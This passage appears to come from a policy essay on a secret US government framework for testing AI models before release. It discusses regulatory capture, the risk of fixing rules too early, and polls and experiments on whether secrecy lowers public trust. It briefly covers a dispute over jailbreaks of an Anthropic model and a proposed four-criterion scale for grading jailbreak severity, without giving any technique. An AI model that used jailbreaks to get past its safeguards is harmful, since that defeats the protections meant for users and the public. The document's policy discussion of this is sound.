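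David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is nearly the opposite accusation. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark sincerely believed their warnings. But a demanding rule is easier for a rich company to follow, whatever the motive behind it. If the rule is hidden, companies also have to find out what it requires. Publication would remove only this second burden, so the coalition and Sacks can both be partly right.

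### The danger of fixing rules too early

A published rule can give companies certainty and still be a bad rule. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the main AI risks are poorly understood and that premature rules could obstruct progress, while thorough research might take decades. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) shared the worry in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that computing thresholds go out of date, and doubted that a regulator could easily keep them current.

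The dispute over Fable 5 shows how this could happen. If Congress had reacted by banning the release of any model with a known jailbreak, the rule would have been clear, but according to Anthropic it would have stopped essentially all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreak. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also expects to keep finding and fixing jailbreaks after release.

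Anthropic's proposed scale would treat jailbreaks differently according to four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

No law could have included this scale in June, because the industry had not agreed on one. Developers expect to revise the draft as they learn more, so a law that copied it today might be out of date in a year.

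A developer that built the $40 million facility to meet a published rule might have to spend another $40 million if officials then replaced the test, for a total of $80 million. That is more than the $70 million it would have paid for waiting too long. Bad rules can also formally remain in force while companies work around them. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own, and thezvi complained that the company treats only its own policy as real.

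Karnofsky proposed releasing safety practices early and improving them often, much as AI companies do with their products. He wanted critics to judge a company's safety framework partly by how often the company revises it. His argument is against rules that are hard to change and doesn't justify keeping rules secret. Federal officials could publish their framework as a first version, revise it twice a year and give developers 60 days' notice of changes that require new equipment.

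Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models, as another way to combine certainty with flexibility. A company would then know long before it finished a model that the rules applied to it, even if officials changed their tests in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since it sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. A size threshold would spare most small developers the cost of planning for a review, but it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

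## Delay, secrecy and public trust

A developer that can't read the testing framework can still ask the NSA about its own model, but members of the public have to decide whether to believe the officials and companies who tell them a model is safe. Most Americans are inclined not to believe them. It is much less clear whether late or unpublished rules contribute to this distrust.

### Doubts about the government

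On May 13–15, 2026, CBS News (2026) and the pollster YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether US government policy "will, or will not, make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". Two-thirds doubted that it would, with 47 percent answering "probably will not" and 20 percent "certainly will not". Only 6 percent were certain that it would.

Four other pollsters have asked similar questions more than once. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) measured people's confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether it has done too little, too much or about the right amount. Fox News asked voters how confident they were in federal regulation, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk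 Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62%, in 2024 | 67%, February 17–23, 2026 (5,119 adults) |
| Quinnipiac | The government is not doing enough | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| Annenberg | The government has done too little | 65%, February 17 to March 20, 2026 (1,330 adults) | 68%, June 16 to July 19, 2026 (1,320 adults) |
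| Fox News | Confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly | 39%, in 2023 | 36%, January 2026 |

All four series moved toward more doubt, but not by much. The changes at Annenberg and Fox are small enough to be chance.

The questions also measure different things. Someone can think that the government has done too little and still expect it to do well once it starts. Quite a few Republicans seem to hold both views. 58 percent of them told Annenberg that the government had done too little, but only 47 percent told CBS that policy would fail to ensure appropriate use.

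| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy will not ensure appropriate use (CBS, May 2026) | 80% | 76% | 47% |
| The government has done too little (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence in the government (Pew, February 2026) | 74% | Counted with the party they lean toward | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies (Pew, February 2026) | 65% | Counted with the party they lean toward | 53% |

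By the autumn, 67 percent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own party would handle it better.

### Doubts about companies and support for rules

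People who distrust the government may distrust AI developers too. Fifty-nine percent of adults told Pew in 2026 that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. In the CBS poll, 78 percent thought AI companies were promoting AI use to gain more power, though most respondents also credited the companies with better motives, such as scientific and medical progress.

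A Quinnipiac poll taken after six companies signed the Accord found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Thirty percent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI so that people could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted to slow it down for the same reason. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Voluntary promises from those leaders therefore fall short of what most people say they want. However, 69 percent also thought it important to keep competing with China, and people answering a poll don't have to choose between that and safety.

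Americans agree less about who should write the rules. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Only 11 percent chose the President, although he has made most of the federal policy since then. A few months later, Annenberg offered a choice between only the federal government and the states. Fifty-two percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and a third weren't sure. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because Fox listed Congress and the President separately and included the tech industry. Neither poll offers much evidence that voters are attached to state regulation for its own sake.

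### Has secrecy lowered trust?

Pew's figures by party suggest that much of the distrust instead reflects people's views of the president in office. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, the Republican figure had fallen by nine points and the Democratic one had risen by 20. These shifts partly cancelled out, leaving an overall increase of five points.

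The Next Web (2026) read the Pew results differently, writing that the public appeared to have noticed the government's failure to produce a coherent framework despite "a scrapped executive order". The timing makes this hard to accept. If the outlet meant the signing that the President canceled on May 21, Pew had finished its interviews three months earlier. Republicans had also become the more trusting party long before then. In a Pew survey of March 2025, two months after the change of president, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. That survey covered about 3,600 people, according to Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site.

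Most of the other trend data are too early as well. Quinnipiac, Fox and CBS did the interviews cited above before the President signed the June 2026 order. The exception is Annenberg, whose second wave began two weeks after the signing and covered the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. But it ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and about two weeks before officials decided to keep the framework's text private.

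Annenberg's design is useful because 1,241 people answered both times. Among them, the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.3 to +7.1), so there may have been no change or a moderate rise. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose by about 12 points over the same period, so the survey could detect a large shift in opinion. Surveying the same people a third time would be the easiest way to check for a change since August, but the Hugging Face disclosure and the Accord would make the cause of any change hard to identify.

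The autumn polls came after the secrecy became known, but most of their questions were new, so the answers cannot be compared with earlier ones. Quinnipiac did repeat its question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Fifty-five percent expected more harm in March and 53 percent in the autumn. But the question is about AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of how people view the government.

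Many people may also be unaware that the framework exists. Nearly a quarter of Annenberg's respondents had heard little or nothing about AI itself. Secrecy can still affect such people indirectly, through journalists, employers or politicians who follow the subject, but the effect would be slow and hard to separate from that of other news.

### What the exit poll measured

Crowell & Moring reported that after the November 2026 midterm elections, many commentators cited an NBC News exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues thought voters had apparently given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

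The total combines 23 percent who answered "crucial" and 33 percent who answered "major". Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, attributed both figures to data centers alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported a similar share for "AI data centers". These may be three descriptions of much the same question. Under any of the three, a voter angry about an electricity bill would give the same answer as one worried about runaway agents.

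The first kind were probably much more common. *The Conversation* published an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reprinted. It asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centers. Twenty-eight percent of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and not all of these will have been thinking of safety tests.

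The exit poll also can't show that the issue changed anyone's vote, since a lifelong Democrat could call data centers a major factor and vote as usual. The August survey is somewhat better evidence, because it found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic even after its researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But most Republican voters also opposed a data center in their area, according to CBS, and mostly voted Republican anyway. Nazzaro and Frazin noted that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher than data centers among voters' concerns.

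The new Congress can reasonably conclude that voters care about what the AI industry builds near their homes. The exit poll doesn't show whether they want the testing framework published.

### Experiments on openness

Researchers have tested whether secrecy itself lowers trust by showing similar people different amounts of information about several kinds of government work. The results are mixed.

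Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Gregory Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. They assigned participants to see more or less open versions of government information, then asked how much they trusted the government. Openness had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust in both countries, with the negative effect stronger in South Korea. People who learn how a decision was made may find it less impressive than they had assumed.

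In *Surfacing the Submerged State*, Ryan Buell, Ethan Porter and Michael Norton (2021) got a more encouraging result from a Boston app that residents use to report potholes and similar problems. Users who received photographs of the city's repairs later submitted about 60 percent more requests. This measures engagement rather than trust, but in a separate experiment, people who saw a simulation of a town government's work also reported more trust. However, the city was showing users completed work, which is the easiest kind of openness for a government.

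In the most relevant experiments, Michael Bang Petersen, Alexander Bor and colleagues (2021) tested messages about a COVID-19 vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance, while others read specific details, either favorable or unfavorable. The unfavorable details made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In August, the White House said its framework was complete without describing it, a statement closer to the vague message than to either specific one.

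None of these studies is about AI. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) came closer in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, which tested how people react when a government uses an algorithm to refuse a visa or flag suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection, although the effects differed between the two cases. If the same is true of safety tests, posting the seven pages online would increase public trust less than publishing a readable account of why a particular model passed.

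There seems to be no published experiment on AI safety rules themselves, though one would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell two random groups that the government tests powerful models before release, and tell one of them that the procedure is secret. Suppose that 65 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second then express little confidence in the government. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, each group would need this many people:

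7.84 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The whole experiment would need about 2,700 people, roughly half as many as Pew interviewed in February. It would measure only the immediate reaction to one piece of information. If people heard about a secret repeatedly for months, it could do more damage, or they could stop noticing it.

### How secrecy could lower trust

Secrecy weakens public trust most directly by preventing outsiders from checking a claim of safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article, argued that the purpose of testing a model is to have someone other than the developer confirm that it is safe. If the public doesn't know who the evaluators are or what they look for, it has to take the government's word as well as the company's.

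An invented example shows how much reassurance this can waste. Suppose that 70 of 100 new models are safe. A strict test passes all 70 and lets through only three of the 30 dangerous ones, so a model that passes is safe with a probability of 70/73, or 96 percent. A test that passes every model adds no information, and the probability stays at 70 percent. Someone who can't see the test and thinks it equally likely to be strict or worthless should be somewhere in between:

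(70 + 70) / (73 + 100) ≈ 81 percent

The government may have run a strict test, but this person's confidence rises by 11 points instead of 26. Publishing the procedure would recover some of the difference. The rest depends on whether people believe the testers can report bad results freely, which is why CAISSI's independence matters.

Silence after an incident can also do harm. People know that officials and companies like to announce good news, so when nobody explains an event, they tend to assume the explanation is bad. The article made this point about favoritism in particular. Even if officials treat every company fairly, they can't easily disprove the suspicion without releasing their criteria.

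A missed date makes the next promise less believable. The public event that officials promised for August probably never took place. That hardly matters by itself, but a reporter who has watched earlier dates pass will be more suspicious of the Accord's deadlines. Secrecy also makes it harder for officials to get credit for the dates they do meet, as they did with the framework, because the public can't judge the quality of the finished work.

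### When publication might lower trust more

Publishing the framework could also make matters worse for the government. Some people now assume that a secret national-security procedure must be strict. If the leaked descriptions are accurate, they would be disappointed, much like the participants in the Dutch and Korean experiments.

Publishing test results could alarm the public more than publishing the rules. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, and one-third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A federal report that a popular model can write working exploits would confirm the fear of hacking, and many readers would miss a later paragraph saying that the developer had added safeguards.

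The vaccine experiments suggest that such a report might make people trust the model less and the testers more. A developer about to launch the model would mostly notice the loss of trust in the model, and officials who want Americans to adopt AI quickly might share its concern. An agency that expects to test models for many years should care more about trust in the testers, because it will need people to believe it when it says that a model is safe.

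Secrecy may also lead people to trust a weak framework that doesn't deserve it. Publishing the framework would then lower their confidence, but the government could win it back by improving the rules.
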